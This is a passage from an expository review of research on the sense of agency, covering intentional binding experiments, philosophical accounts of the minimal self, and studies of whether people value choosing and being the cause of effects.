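With warning, the 43 people in this experiment judged the gap as no shorter after a voluntary press than after a passive one, but as shorter after both than after the external tone. A second experiment, with a visual outcome, gave the same pattern. Kong and colleagues conclude that binding comes from prediction and from combining sensory information, including the feeling of movement. They had not registered their analysis in advance, and they increased their sample after finding no difference among the first 24 people, though this was to give the effect a better chance of appearing. Earlier experiments with predictable passive movements had mixed results. One found no extra binding for voluntary actions, and another found some with a gap of 600 ms but not with one of 250 ms.

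Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), a group in Würzburg, took the opposite approach in *Intentional Binding*, keeping a voluntary action in both conditions and changing only whether people felt responsible for the outcome. They first showed that their task could produce the usual effect. Forty people pressed a key that turned a white symbol yellow after a delay, then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the delay had lasted. They underestimated it by 149 ms on average, compared with 79 ms when they only watched a symbol appear and change colour.

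In the second experiment, people also pressed a key in the comparison condition. There, the symbols had been changing colour at random, and they changed once more after the press. The press triggered this last change, but it looked as if it would have happened anyway. People felt responsible for turning the white symbol yellow but not for the random-looking change. Yet they underestimated the delay by 131 ms in the first case and 143 ms in the second. A Bayesian analysis, done after the researchers had seen this result, favoured no difference by about seven to one.

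A defender of intentional binding might reply that people's brains had detected the real connection between the key press and the last colour change, even though the people hadn't noticed it. But then binding can occur without any judgement of responsibility, so it would still be a poor substitute for asking people.

### What the defenders can say

Intention may still increase binding, even though binding can happen without it. *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency* (Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues, 2020) describes a view on which two mechanisms produce binding, one based on belief in a causal connection and the other on the sense of agency. Both would operate when people act voluntarily, which would explain why many experiments find more binding then. The large 2025 review of binding studies also found bigger effects for more voluntary actions, although combining experiments doesn't remove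 any confounds they share.

Hoerl and colleagues explore a simpler explanation, in which all binding comes from belief in causation and acting voluntarily strengthens that belief. Someone who decides when to press a key has good evidence that the press causes the tone, because a hidden event is unlikely to be causing both. This could also explain the coercion results without a special signal for lost self-direction. An order makes the experimenter another possible cause of the tone, which might weaken the perceived link between the key press and the tone.

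Brain recordings offer the defenders some support. In *Motor beta oscillations contribute to the temporal binding effect*, Ulloa, Vastano and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 28 people who lifted a finger in response to a number and then estimated the delay before a tone. Beta rhythms, which are linked to movement, normally weaken when people move. People showed more binding on trials where these rhythms weakened less. This suggests that the motor system contributes to the effect, but everyone moved voluntarily on every trial, so the experiment can't show that intention is what matters. However, Ulloa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, involving imagined movements and a robotic grasp, in which more binding went with greater weakening of the beta rhythm.

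### How reliable is the measure?

A group average can show binding even if many individuals don't. A conference abstract, *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, reports that 15 of 35 people in a pilot study and 11 of 20 in a public dataset had an average shift in the direction opposite to binding for either the action or the outcome.

Noise could account for some of these cases. In the 2002 experiment, people's reports of when they pressed the key varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about 60 ms. If everyone had the same true shift of 15 ms and the trials were independent, about one person in seven would show a shift in the wrong direction after 40 trials in each block. The proportions in the abstract are much higher, although those studies may have been noisier. Either way, one person's binding score is weak evidence of that person's sense of agency.

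The two main ways of measuring binding also give conflicting results. Kong and colleagues point out that as delays get longer, binding tends to shrink when people use the clock but grow when they estimate intervals. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a 2022 study by Siebertz and Jansen in which people's scores on the two measures were uncorrelated.

Even two versions of the interval task can give conflicting results. In *Method matters* (2026), Silver, Tatler and colleagues tested people online with seven delays between 0.2 and 2.6 seconds. Some people typed an estimate of the delay and others reproduced it with two key presses. In the first experiment, which analysed data from 136 people, the difference between acting and watching depended on the method at five of the seven delays. Where acting made a difference, people who only watched generally gave shorter answers, which is the opposite of what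 intentional binding predicts.

Silver and colleagues attribute the direction of their result to a flaw in their watching condition. The button on the screen went down instantly, whereas people who press a real key may start counting when they begin to move. This flaw doesn't explain why the two methods disagreed. The results may not apply to well-controlled laboratory experiments, but they make it risky to compare studies that measure perceived time in different ways.

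Researchers have also used binding to study how people act together with machines. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional Binding Reflects Pair Dynamics and Sense of Agency*, had people press a button alone, jointly with a computer, or jointly with another person, using devices that let each partner feel the other's force. The type of partner had no overall effect on binding. Within human pairs, people who reported a stronger sense of agency showed more binding, and this matched who was leading the movement. The study found no such relationship when the partner was a computer.

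So binding and the sense of agency can go together. But Woolford and Suzuki suggest that binding mainly reflects how well movements and their sensory results can be predicted, rather than intention or social setting. They conclude that binding alone is not enough to identify human-like agency in an artificial system. A robot that judged its own actions and their effects as close together in time might simply be good at predicting them.

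### Authorship without a preference

The evidence best supports the view that binding occurs when the brain has linked two events, through prediction, perceived causation or the feeling of movement. Voluntary action often strengthens these links. Intention may have a separate effect, but the experiments that control best for predictability and movement have mostly failed to find one. The coercion results are therefore weak evidence that the brain registers a loss of self-direction. The responsibility ratings from the same research are more direct, but participants may understate their responsibility to excuse themselves, which is the problem that measuring binding was supposed to avoid.

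Even a perfect measure of authorship would not measure whether an agent wants to make its own choices. Two agents in Caspar and colleagues' experiment could show the same large drop in authorship when the experimenter gives the orders, yet one might resent the orders while the other is relieved not to have to decide whether to shock someone. The experimenter could tell them apart by letting each give up some earnings to make the choice themselves, with the same shocks and payments to follow either way.

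## What is the minimal self, and does it already care about anything?

The minimal self is the simplest form of selfhood, which a creature can have from moment to moment without memory, language or a life story. If it includes both a sense of agency and some kind of caring, the wish for self-direction might not need a separate source. Whether it includes them depends on which account is right. Some philosophers reject the idea of a minimal self, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, though researchers in cognitive science and psychiatry use it widely.

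### Ownership and agency

Gallagher (2000), in *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, contrasts the minimal self with the narrative self, the self-image that people build from the stories they and others tell about them. The narrative self has a past and a future, so it depends on memory and a sense of time. Gallagher mentions a boy, born with damage to the right side and front of the brain, whose amnesia was so severe that he couldn't put events in order or mark where a story began and ended. Some of what people mean by wanting independence, such as being proud of never needing help, belongs to the narrative self. The question is whether any of that wanting is already present in the minimal self.

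Gallagher divides the minimal self into a sense of agency and a sense of ownership, which here covers experiences as well as the body. When someone pushes you from behind, you have the sense of ownership without the sense of agency, because you feel that you are moving but not that you are causing the movement.

A person who stumbles after a push still has a minimal self, so a sense of agency seems to be a usual but not necessary part of it. Gallagher's description doesn't include caring. The person may be furious about the push or amused by it, and the senses of ownership and agency would be the same either way.

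Kalckert and Ehrsson (2012), in *Moving a rubber hand that feels like your own*, separated ownership from agency experimentally, using the wooden-hand illusion that Abdulkarim and colleagues later used in a brain-scanning study. In one experiment, 32 people either tapped their own hidden finger, which moved the wooden hand's finger through a rod, or relaxed while the experimenter moved both fingers. The wooden hand lay either in a natural position or reversed.

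After three minutes in each condition, people rated four statements about ownership, such as "I felt as if the rubber hand was my hand", and four about agency, such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw". The scale ran from −3 (totally disagree) to +3 (totally agree).

| Who moved the finger | Position of wooden hand | Ownership | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Natural | 2.12 | 2.52 |
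| Participant | Reversed | −0.62 | 2.20 |
| Experimenter | Natural | 1.57 | −0.61 |
| Experimenter | Reversed | −0.91 | −1.50 |

In line with the pattern described earlier, the hand's position mainly affected ratings of ownership, and who moved the finger mainly affected ratings of agency. Ownership and agency still influenced each other a little, since each was strongest when the other was present. Abdulkarim and colleagues also found that people felt more ownership when they moved the finger themselves, but the hand's position made no difference to agency in their experiment. *Interplay of Agency and Ownership* (Braun, Thorne and colleagues, 2014), from another laboratory, likewise found that reported ownership depended mainly on the hand's position.

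Ratings can reflect what people think an experimenter wants to hear, so Kalckert and Ehrsson also asked a separate group of twenty to close their eyes and point to where their hidden finger was. After the wooden finger had moved in step with their own, people pointed 1.7 cm closer to the wooden hand than before. They showed no such shift when the wooden finger moved half a second late. People who reported more ownership shifted further, but ratings of agency did not detectably predict the shift.

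### A self without control

In *Full-body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood*, Blanke and Metzinger (2009) object that illusions about one hand may not affect the minimal self, because a person whose hand no longer feels like theirs is still somebody. They turn instead to illusions about the whole body. They use "minimal phenomenal selfhood" to mean the basic conscious experience of being someone. Its three features are identifying with a body as a whole, experiencing oneself as being at a particular place and time, and having a point of view in a purely geometrical sense, like the position of a camera.

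Their main experimental evidence comes from Lenggenhager and colleagues, who filmed people from behind and showed them the video through a headset, so that they saw their own back in front of them. An experimenter stroked their real back. When people saw and felt the strokes at the same time, they felt as if the body in front of them was their own, and they judged themselves to be closer to it than they were. The illusion also worked with a fake body, but it was weak or absent with a rectangular object, and it disappeared when the strokes they saw and felt were out of sync. In Ehrsson's version, people felt they were at the camera's position behind their body.

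The participants didn't have to do anything, yet the stroking changed where they felt they were and which body they felt was theirs. Blanke and Metzinger conclude that a passive experience of owning a body is enough for minimal selfhood. They accept that controlling a body in childhood helps to bring this experience about in practically all humans, but they don't think it is necessary in the way that oxygen is necessary for a flame. They compare it to the hand that strikes a match, which a machine could replace. They think even an artificial system with no means of acting could, in principle, have a minimal self.

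The experiments don't establish that much, because everyone in them had been controlling a body for years and could have stepped away at any moment. Blanke and Metzinger describe the minimal self as a representation that makes the whole body available for attention and control. This suggests that a minimal self can exist while it isn't controlling anything, but it is less clear whether one could exist without ever having been able to control anything.

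People can also keep control of their movements without feeling that their body is their own. *Weakening the subjective sensation of own hand ownership* mentions a patient with damage to the right side of the brain who felt that his entire body was not his, but apparently planned and carried out movements without difficulty.

None of Blanke and Metzinger's three features is a preference. Together they are like a "you are here" marker on a map, which shows a position but doesn't set a destination. Blanke and Metzinger hold that an emotion becomes one's own by entering the self-model, and Metzinger has argued something similar about preferences. This explains whose emotion it is, but assumes that something else produced it.

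### Experience as mine

The philosopher Dan Zahavi defends a still thinner minimal self, which doesn't even require a felt body. In *For-Me-Ness*, Zahavi and Kriegel compare seeing an apple with remembering a banana. The objects and the mental acts differ, but in both cases there is something it is like *for you* to have the experience. They call this feature "for-me-ness". It is the way in which every experience is given to whoever has it, not an extra sensation like the taste of lemon. They attribute it to every conscious creature, including animals that have no concept of themselves.

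For-me-ness doesn't include agency, since it survives even when people don't recognise themselves as the author of their thoughts. Some people with schizophrenia report that someone else has put thoughts into their mind. One patient whom Gallagher quotes attributed hers to "this chap, Chris". Zahavi and Kriegel point out that such patients complain because they are the ones experiencing the thoughts.

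The minimal self does not include caring either. Zahavi (2018), in *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood*, distinguishes the minimal sense in which an experience is mine from a richer sense that includes familiarity and endorsement. The richer sense can be disturbed or perhaps completely absent while the minimal one remains. If so, a minimal self can lack autonomy in Ryan and Deci's sense, which is endorsing what one does.

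Critics doubt that ordinary experience includes even this much self. Howell and Thompson suggest that experiences may seem to be mine only when I stop to think about them. They compare assuming otherwise to thinking that the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever you open the door. Zahavi replies that feeling joy is obviously different from seeing joy in someone else's face, whether or not one reflects on it. This shows that people have a special kind of access to their own experiences. It is less clear that having this access means being aware of a self, and Zahavi grants that part of the dispute is about how to use the word "self".

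Other critics think the minimal self is too thin to count as a self. *The Experiential Self* describes the view that who we are depends on our commitments and on what we endorse, rather than on any built-in feature of experience. Such a self cares about things by definition, but it is no longer minimal, because having commitments takes more than consciousness.

### Selves that start from feeling

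Several neuroscientists begin instead with the body's needs. In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), Antonio Damasio proposed that a "core self" arises when the brain represents how an object is changing the state of the body. When a child touches a hot pan, their brain represents the pan, the change in their body and the connection between the two, and the child feels that this is happening to them. He also proposed that representations of bodily states shape emotional feelings, an idea that *Human self and Neurosurgery* summarises as a link between sensing the inside of the body and self-awareness. So a core self cares about what happens to its body. It doesn't have to be acting to care, since the pan would also hurt if someone else pressed the child's hand against it.

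Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals, located the core self in evolutionarily old circuits deep beneath the cortex. These circuits produce basic emotions such as fear and rage, and the movements that accompany them, such as fleeing and attacking. Panksepp's core self is therefore ready to act as well as to feel, but being ready to flee is different from registering that one is causing oneself to run.

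Panksepp also thought that restraint can trigger the rage circuits. An animal that struggles when held down does seem to want to move freely again, and this is the closest any of these accounts comes to a built-in wish for self-direction. But the struggle comes from a specific emotional circuit, the kind of separate drive Byrnes has in mind, and not from the animal's model of itself as the author of its actions. The wish is also narrower than a wish for self-direction, since an animal can move freely while somebody else decides what it eats and where it sleeps.

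Anil Seth has proposed that selfhood is rooted in predicting and regulating the body. The brain predicts interoceptive signals, which carry information from inside the body about things like temperature and heartbeat, and compares its predictions with the signals that arrive. *An Embodied Cognition Perspective on the Role of Interoception* explains that the brain can reduce any mismatch by updating its model or by acting, for example through a reflex. The sense of self rests on the resulting models of the body. The proposal is part of a wider theory, active inference, which treats action in general as a way of making predictions come true.

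According to *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, the brain's predictions about the body work as set points, which reflexes and behaviour bring about. This differs from the comparator model, in which a joystick player can remove an error by learning to expect the computer's help. A cold infant can't get warm by learning to expect a low body temperature. Some set points hardly move, while others vary with the situation. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* gives the example of blood pressure, which has to fluctuate more than blood oxygen. When set points vary, the brain must forecast what the body will need. A system organised like this treats some bodily states as better than others, so on Seth's view a self has something at stake from the beginning.

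### From bodily needs to self-direction

A simple formula shows what such a self cares about. Suppose that an infant's only needs are warmth and food, and that its discomfort is

D = a(T − 37)² + b(G − 5)²

where T is body temperature in degrees Celsius, G is blood sugar in millimoles per litre, and a and b are how much each need matters. If the infant's temperature falls to 36.4 degrees, the first term rises from zero to 0.36a. It returns to zero if the infant's body burns fat to produce heat, and it returns to zero if a parent adds a blanket. The formula contains no term for who solved the problem.

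In the earlier equation for the wish for self-direction, this kind of caring belongs in ΔR, the difference in expected results, rather than in w. An infant with no other motives would be happy for someone else to provide everything. Real infants often mind who looks after them, and may refuse a stranger but settle with a parent. This shows that they want a particular person to provide the milk, which is different from wanting to provide it themselves.

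A defender of Seth's view can reply that nobody else could provide everything an infant needs. A parent can offer milk, but the infant has to suck, swallow and digest it, and has to cry to show hunger. The infant's brain is also the only one that receives signals directly from its body, so it can best predict what the body will need. If others somehow did all the regulating, the infant would have no use for a model of its body and, on this account, might not have a self. Being a self would then always involve acting on one's own behalf.

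This is a good reason to think that some kind of agency belongs to the minimal self, at least in living things, and it counts against Blanke and Metzinger's idea of a self that has no means of acting. But much of the acting is reflexive. An infant whose body burns fat to keep warm hasn't chosen to do so and probably doesn't register having done it. Having to act also doesn't mean valuing being the one who acts. A pacemaker takes over part of the heart's regulation, and someone who has one can be glad of it without wishing to set the rhythm themselves.

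The reply does show why a self with bodily needs would often want control as a means of meeting them. Caregivers are sometimes slow, and they can mistake hunger for cold. An infant that gets food faster by reaching for it than by crying has a reason to prefer reaching, but that reason would disappear if the caregiver became just as fast and reliable.

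## Do people value being the cause for its own sake?

If reaching and crying worked equally well for getting milk, an infant who enjoyed making things happen would still have a reason to reach. Around 1900, the German philosopher Karl Groos described a "joy in being a cause" in children who make a clatter or play in puddles. In 1959, the American psychologist Robert White argued that hunger, fear and other basic drives can't explain why safe, well-fed children and animals explore and play so much. He proposed a separate motive to have an effect on the world, which he called effectance. White thought it evolved because play makes animals more competent. That may explain why the motive exists, but a child splashing in a puddle doesn't have competence in mind.

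De Charms went further in 1968, proposing that people strive to be the origin of their behaviour and not a pawn. A child who jumps in a puddle because an older sister said to makes just as big a splash as one who decided to, which should satisfy effectance, but the idea came from the sister. Evidence that people like having effects therefore supports White more than de Charms.

### Infants and mobiles

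In 1969 Carolyn and David Rovee tied ribbons from young infants' ankles to mobiles above their cribs, so that kicking moved the mobiles. The infants soon kicked much more than before. Other infants, who saw the mobile move regardless of their kicks, did not, so the sight of it moving didn't by itself explain the extra kicking.

This may show that infants enjoy being the cause, but they may just like watching the mobile move and so repeat whatever movement comes before it. In 2018 Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues tested the second explanation with a "babybot", a simulated infant that learned from reinforcement but had no representation of itself as a cause. The babybot also came to move the connected limb more, so extra kicking is not enough to show that an infant has a sense of agency.

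Other infant evidence faces the same objection, that an infant could learn to expect one event after another without representing itself as the cause. *Motivation from Agency and Reward in Typical Development and Autism* (Valori, Carnevali and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers broke the link between infants' movements and their effects. Some infants showed a brain response associated with violated expectations, and moved less afterwards. At around nine months, infants also respond faster to events they have produced themselves.

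Aliza Sloan, Nancy Jones and Scott Kelso (2023) looked for better evidence by tracking the movements of both the mobile and infants aged three to four months. They found that coordination between the two could change abruptly, which they interpret as infants suddenly discovering their own agency. In their account, stillness matters as well as movement, because an infant who stops kicking and sees the mobile stop can compare acting with not acting. A sudden change is what we would expect from a discovery, but it isn't conclusive, because kicking moves the mobile, which encourages more kicking, and this feedback could also produce a sudden change in a babybot.

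Infants' reactions are better evidence for Groos's joy in being a cause. In 1972 John Watson and Craig Ramey gave some families a mobile that turned when their eight-week-old pressed their head against a pillow. Mothers reported that the infants smiled and cooed at it after a few days. Infants whose mobile turned by itself did this much less. Both groups saw a moving mobile, so control seems to have added something enjoyable. However, the infants could have enjoyed correctly predicting the mobile's movements without any sense that they were causing them.

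### Paying to choose

Experiments with adults mostly study choice, which is closer to what de Charms had in mind. In Leotti and Delgado's *The Inherent Reward of Choice* (2011), people saw a cue showing whether they could choose between two keys or had to press the one the computer selected. Choosing made no difference to their average winnings, but they still liked the cue for choice more, and anticipating a choice increased activity in brain circuits involved in processing rewards.

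Leotti and Delgado made the actual results equal whether or not people chose, but people could still have believed that they would win more by choosing. Many people look for patterns in random outcomes, and someone who expects to find one has a reason to choose even if they don't value choosing for its own sake. Leotti and Delgado's later study, *The Value of Exercising Control Over Monetary Gains and Losses*, gives this explanation some support. People preferred the cue for choice when they might win money, but on average they showed no preference when they might lose it. If people valued choosing in itself, they should have valued it in both cases.

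*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) dealt with expectations and attitudes to risk more carefully. One player, the principal, could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or delegate both decisions to a player with different interests and require a minimum level of effort. The researchers found the lowest requirement at which the principal was willing to delegate. This gave them two options that the principal considered equally good, one with control and one without.

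Each option amounted to a lottery with known odds and payoffs. In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers presented these lotteries without mentioning control, and asked what guaranteed sum would be worth as much as each one. If C is this sum for the lottery with control, D is the sum for the lottery without it, and v is the value of holding the decision right, then:

C + v = D, so v = D − C

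Suppose a principal is indifferent between keeping control and delegating, but later values the control lottery at 100 points and the delegation lottery at 115. Control itself must have been worth 15 points to them. A principal who dislikes risk will give lower values to risky lotteries in both parts of the experiment, so risk aversion can't easily explain the difference. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of people put a positive value on the right to decide.

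Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, whose experiment with shapes and a paid advisor appeared earlier, approached the same problem by allowing for overconfidence and also measuring people's attitudes to risk with a separate gambling task. Someone who only wanted money would have delegated on half the trials, but people delegated on 29%. They kept the choice for themselves nearly half the time when the advisor was the better bet, and delegated only 5% of the time when the advisor was the worse bet. Their reluctance to delegate cost them about £0.70 per trial.

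These figures were almost the same whether people were trying to win money or avoid losing it, which conflicts with Leotti and Delgado's results for losses. The results may differ because Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured what people did, while Leotti and Delgado asked people how much they liked a cue. A person may dislike the prospect of an unpleasant decision but still prefer to make it themselves.

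### Paying not to choose

People sometimes give up money to avoid a choice. In a 2006 experiment, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes gave people $10 to divide with a stranger however they liked. Before the stranger heard about the game, the researchers offered people the option of leaving with $9, in which case the stranger would never know about it. About a third accepted, even though they could have stayed and kept all $10. Almost nobody paid to leave when the stranger wasn't going to find out about the game anyway. People apparently paid to give up the choice so that they wouldn't disappoint someone.

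Choosing can also be hard work. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* (Kaiser, Buciuman and colleagues, 2021) reports that some choice generally improves people's mood, but too many options can make it worse. Valori and colleagues' review describes a similar pattern in school-age children, who are happier when they can choose but may feel worse about a bad result when they made the choice than when they had none.

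*Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* reports that people whose own decisions were ineffective gave up their freedom of choice to coercive leaders in return for economic security.

These people may still value choosing. In the earlier equation, a large enough difference in results (ΔR) or side benefits (ΔB) can outweigh a positive wish for self-direction (w). But the evidence suggests that w is often small enough for guilt, effort or the prospect of a better income to outweigh it.

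### A worthless flash

The most direct tests of whether agency motivates people use effects that nobody has a reason to want. Eitam, Kennedy and Higgins (2013), in *Motivation from control*, asked people to press one of four keys to match the position of a circle falling down a screen. People responded faster when the circle flashed white immediately than when it flashed 300 or 600 milliseconds later. They did so even when the researchers told them the flash was irrelevant, and when they received separate feedback on their accuracy.

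In *I control therefore I do* (2015), Karsh and Eitam had people press one of four keys each time a prompt appeared, choosing as randomly as possible. In one group, the four keys made a white dot appear on 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% of presses, respectively. People in this group pressed the more reliable keys faster and more often, although this made their choices less random. People showed no such preference when every key worked 90% of the time or when none worked.

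Karsh and Eitam explain these results with the control-based response selection framework. It holds that evidence of having caused something is rewarding, so people more often select the actions that provide it and perform them faster. The same conditions should therefore affect both motivation and the sense of agency. Consistent with this, Karsh, Eitam and colleagues found in *Bootstrapping agency* (2016) that the timing and location of an effect influenced both how much agency people reported and how quickly and often they responded.

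An independent laboratory in Japan has replicated the effect on speed. Tanaka, Watanabe and Tanaka (2020), in *Immediate action effects motivate actions based on the stimulus–response relationship*, assigned 72 people to three groups. When people pressed a key, the circle disappeared at once in one group, after 600 ms in another, and not at all in the third. People responded fastest when it disappeared at once. Those in the 600 ms group were no faster than those for whom it never disappeared.

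The newest replication also found an effect on choice. In the last of three experiments in *How agency shapes behavior and performance* (Karsh, 2026), 55 students chose between two keys when they saw a coloured circle. For each colour, only one key made the circle flash. The students were supposed to choose randomly, but 68% of the time they chose the key that worked. They pressed it about 10 ms more slowly than the other key, though. Karsh suggests that they were trying to learn the rule, which would also give them a reason to keep pressing the key that worked.

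But people don't always prefer an action that has an effect. Valori, Carnevali and Farroni (2023), in *Agency and reward across development and in autism*, gave a version of the task to 110 children and adults, half of them autistic. Participants fed animals on a tablet by choosing one of three candies, which made a meaningless circle appear 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. The circle's probability did not affect how fast they responded, and they did not prefer the candy that produced it most often. When a smiley face replaced the circle, they did choose the more reliable candy more often.

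Valori and colleagues mention that their sample may have been too small and that the story about feeding animals may have distracted people from the circle. Another problem is that the animal disappeared as soon as people chose any candy, even when no circle followed. A disappearing target made people faster in Tanaka and colleagues' experiment, so all three candies may have given people the same evidence of control.

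### Reliable effects without real control

An effect can reliably follow an action without depending on it. If you clap in a rainstorm, a raindrop will hit you every time, but it would have hit you anyway. What matters for control is the contingency:

ΔP = P(effect | you act) − P(effect | you don't act)

If a dot follows 90% of key presses and never appears otherwise, the contingency is 0.9. If the dot also appears nearly all the time without a press, the contingency is close to zero.

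Penton, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of action–outcome contingency on motivation from control*, tested whether people are motivated by contingency or just by how often an effect follows their action. Fifty-six people pressed four keys that produced a dot 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the time. In some blocks the computer also made dots appear by itself. If control is what motivates people, they should lose their preference for the reliable keys when the computer produces more dots. The average response times, in milliseconds, were:

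| Dots from the computer | 0% key | 30% key | 60% key | 90% key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of trials | 532 | 527 | 524 | 522 |
| 30% of trials | 518 | 521 | 532 | 523 |
| 60% of trials | 526 | 524 | 518 | 528 |
| 90% of trials | 521 | 514 | 525 | 518 |

When the computer produced no dots, people responded about 10 ms faster with the most reliable key than with the key that never worked. The differences between keys were not statistically significant when the computer produced dots on 60% or 90% of trials. Penton and colleagues conclude that contingency influences speed. But when the computer produced dots on 30% of trials, the differences were also significant, and people were fastest with the key that never worked, which the framework doesn't predict.

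Contingency had no detectable effect on which keys people chose. Across all conditions they pressed the 90% key on 26% of trials and the 0% key on 25%, so any preference for the reliable key was very small.

Karsh cites a 2022 study by Hemed and colleagues that found almost the opposite. In that study, people's speed depended mainly on how often an effect followed an action, while their choices also depended on how often the effect occurred without the action. This fits the framework better, which holds that a simple check on movements controls speed and that beliefs about what one controls also influence choice. Because the two studies conflict, it is still unclear whether people are motivated by real control or by effects that regularly follow what they do.

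### Authorship or a good prediction?

Even if control is rewarding, the reward may not come from feeling like the author of an effect. The comparator could produce that reward whenever an effect matches the brain's prediction. Penton and colleagues didn't measure the sense of agency, and they acknowledge that they only assumed its role. In Karsh and Eitam's work, people rated their agency at the end of the task, so their ratings don't show that the feeling caused their earlier choices.

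The effect on speed looks more like the result of a match. It depends on precise timing, and according to *Atypical Impact of Action Effect Delay on Motor Performance in Autism*, the brain may not connect a movement with an effect that comes more than about 300 ms later. People can still judge that they caused an effect after a longer delay, such as when they call a lift and it arrives slowly. If this judgement were the source of the reward, a 600 ms delay shouldn't have removed the benefit.

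However, a match can't be the whole explanation. People in Tanaka and colleagues' delayed group had the same 600 ms delay for 480 trials, plenty of time to learn when the circle would disappear, yet they showed no sign of catching up with the immediate group. Perhaps the motor system can't learn to predict such a long delay, or perhaps immediate effects are useful for some other reason.

Tanaka and colleagues also found that people made the same key press faster in response to stimuli for which it had an immediate effect than to stimuli for which the effect was delayed. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the combination of stimulus and response, not on the action alone. Karsh's recent experiments suggest that people learn both about actions alone and about these combinations, but the average benefit of an immediate effect was only 4 to 6 ms.

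Choice may depend more on what people believe they control. Just over half of Karsh's 55 students could later say which keys had worked with which colours. These students had chosen the effective key 78% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. The 56% was only weak evidence of a preference, since the confidence interval ran from 49% to 63%. Knowing that you control something may make you choose it more, or choosing the effective key more often may have given students more opportunities to learn the rule.

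Karsh, Hemed and colleagues (2020), in *The Differential Impact of a Response’s Effectiveness and its Monetary Value*, asked whether the reward from having an effect works like an ordinary reward. In their version of the falling-circle task, a correct key press turned the circle into a coin that people would receive. In two follow-up experiments, people responded equally fast for coins worth about 30 cents (506 ms on average) and coins worth less than one cent (508 ms). Karsh and colleagues conclude that response speed depends on having an effect, not on the effect's monetary value.

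But both groups were slower than people whose key presses had no visible effect, who averaged 465 ms. This is the reverse of the usual result. The money may have made people more careful, since some seem to have traded speed for accuracy. An earlier study that Karsh and colleagues cite gives better support for a separate mechanism. In that study, people with major depression sped up at least as much as healthy people, although depression often weakens responses to ordinary rewards.

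None of these experiments shows that people need to model themselves as authors to be motivated by the effects of their actions. A simple robot that received a small reward each time an effect matched its prediction might also come to favour keys that work. It would need a forward model to make these predictions, but no representation of who was acting.

### Success feels like control

Liking an outcome can also make people feel they caused it. Kaiser and colleagues found that people usually report more agency when an action leads to something good, such as a pleasant chord, a smiling face or a win at gambling. This may be because people tend to take credit for successes and blame other things for failures. Valori and colleagues' review mentions that when children aged eight to ten hadn't caused an outcome, they judged this correctly if the outcome was bad but took credit for it if it was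 good.

The joystick players who felt in control because the cursor stayed on target may have been doing something similar. Mood alone seems to matter less, at least for how much agency people report. In one experiment, a stressful public test did not change how much agency participants reported over neutral effects.

Results from indirect measures are less clear. Some experiments found less binding for bad outcomes, while others found no difference. In learning tasks, binding was stronger on the trial after a mistake. Binding may not measure agency at all, so the ratings are easier to interpret here, even though people may flatter themselves when giving them.

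This influence of outcomes makes correlations between agency and enjoyment hard to interpret. If people who feel more in control of a game enjoy it more, control may make the game enjoyable, or they may feel in control because they are winning. The experiments with flashes avoid this problem because the researchers decide which keys work.

Outcomes and agency may also combine to create a preference for choosing. Kaiser and colleagues describe an experiment by Chambon and colleagues in which people learned more from good results when they had chosen freely than when they had no choice, but did not learn more from bad ones. A simple model shows what this could do. Suppose that someone updates the value V of an option after each result r:

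V ← V + α(r − V)

Here α is the learning rate, which can be different for results that are better (α₊) or worse (α₋) than expected. If the option pays 1 with probability p and otherwise pays 0, its average value settles near:

V = pα₊ / [pα₊ + (1 − p)α₋]

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.5. If someone else chooses and both learning rates are 0.2, V is 0.5, which is correct. If the person chooses and α₊ rises to 0.3, V becomes 0.6, so choosing seems 20% better even though the payoffs haven't changed. If the possible results were 0 and −1 instead, choosing would raise V from −0.5 to −0.4.

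In this way, the sense of agency could cause a preference for choosing without a separate drive for self-direction. But the model may not explain all of Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' results. People who overvalue their own choices should also overestimate their own accuracy, and most of the premium remained after the researchers accounted for overestimation. The model could explain the remaining premium only if people's learned preferences are stronger than their stated beliefs suggest.

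### Causing something on command

In Eitam and colleagues' task, the falling circle determined which key people had to press, but immediate flashes still made them faster. Whatever reward they got from having an effect, they got while following instructions. A person could therefore have plenty of Groos's joy in being a cause while somebody else made all the decisions.

Kaiser and colleagues describe an experiment by Hassall and colleagues that compared brain responses to a reward that people received without acting, one they got by pressing a required key, and one they got by pressing a key of their choice. The response was stronger when people chose the key, but pressing a required key made no difference compared with not acting. This is evidence that choosing an action matters more than performing one, at least when a reward is at stake.

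But wanting to choose is different from objecting when another person chooses. The advisors in Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' experiment were computer programs, and participants knew it. Bartling and colleagues' game is a better test because the principal hands the decision to another person. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* investigated what explains the premium in this kind of game, with participants in France and Japan. It did not find in either country that people valued the decision right because they wanted power over the other player or independence from them.

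## Can the sense of authorship and the wish for self-direction be lost separately?

Brain damage sometimes takes away one capacity and leaves another intact. A double dissociation occurs when one patient has lost the first capacity but kept the second, and another patient shows the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, which is language. Damage to Broca's area impairs people's ability to produce speech, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs their ability to understand it.

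A single patient who has lost one capacity and kept the other doesn't show that the two depend on different processes, because one may just be more fragile. Suppose that one brain process supports both the sense of authorship and the wish for self-direction. On a scale from 0 to 100, authorship needs the process to have a strength of 20, and the wish needs 60. An injury that cuts the strength to 40 removes the wish and spares authorship, but no injury can do the reverse. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a general proof that comparing two patients can rule out a single process. If the second patient has less of the sense of authorship than the first but more of the wish, the process would have to be weaker in the second patient to explain the first difference and stronger to explain the other. That's impossible, so the two capacities can't depend on that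 process alone.

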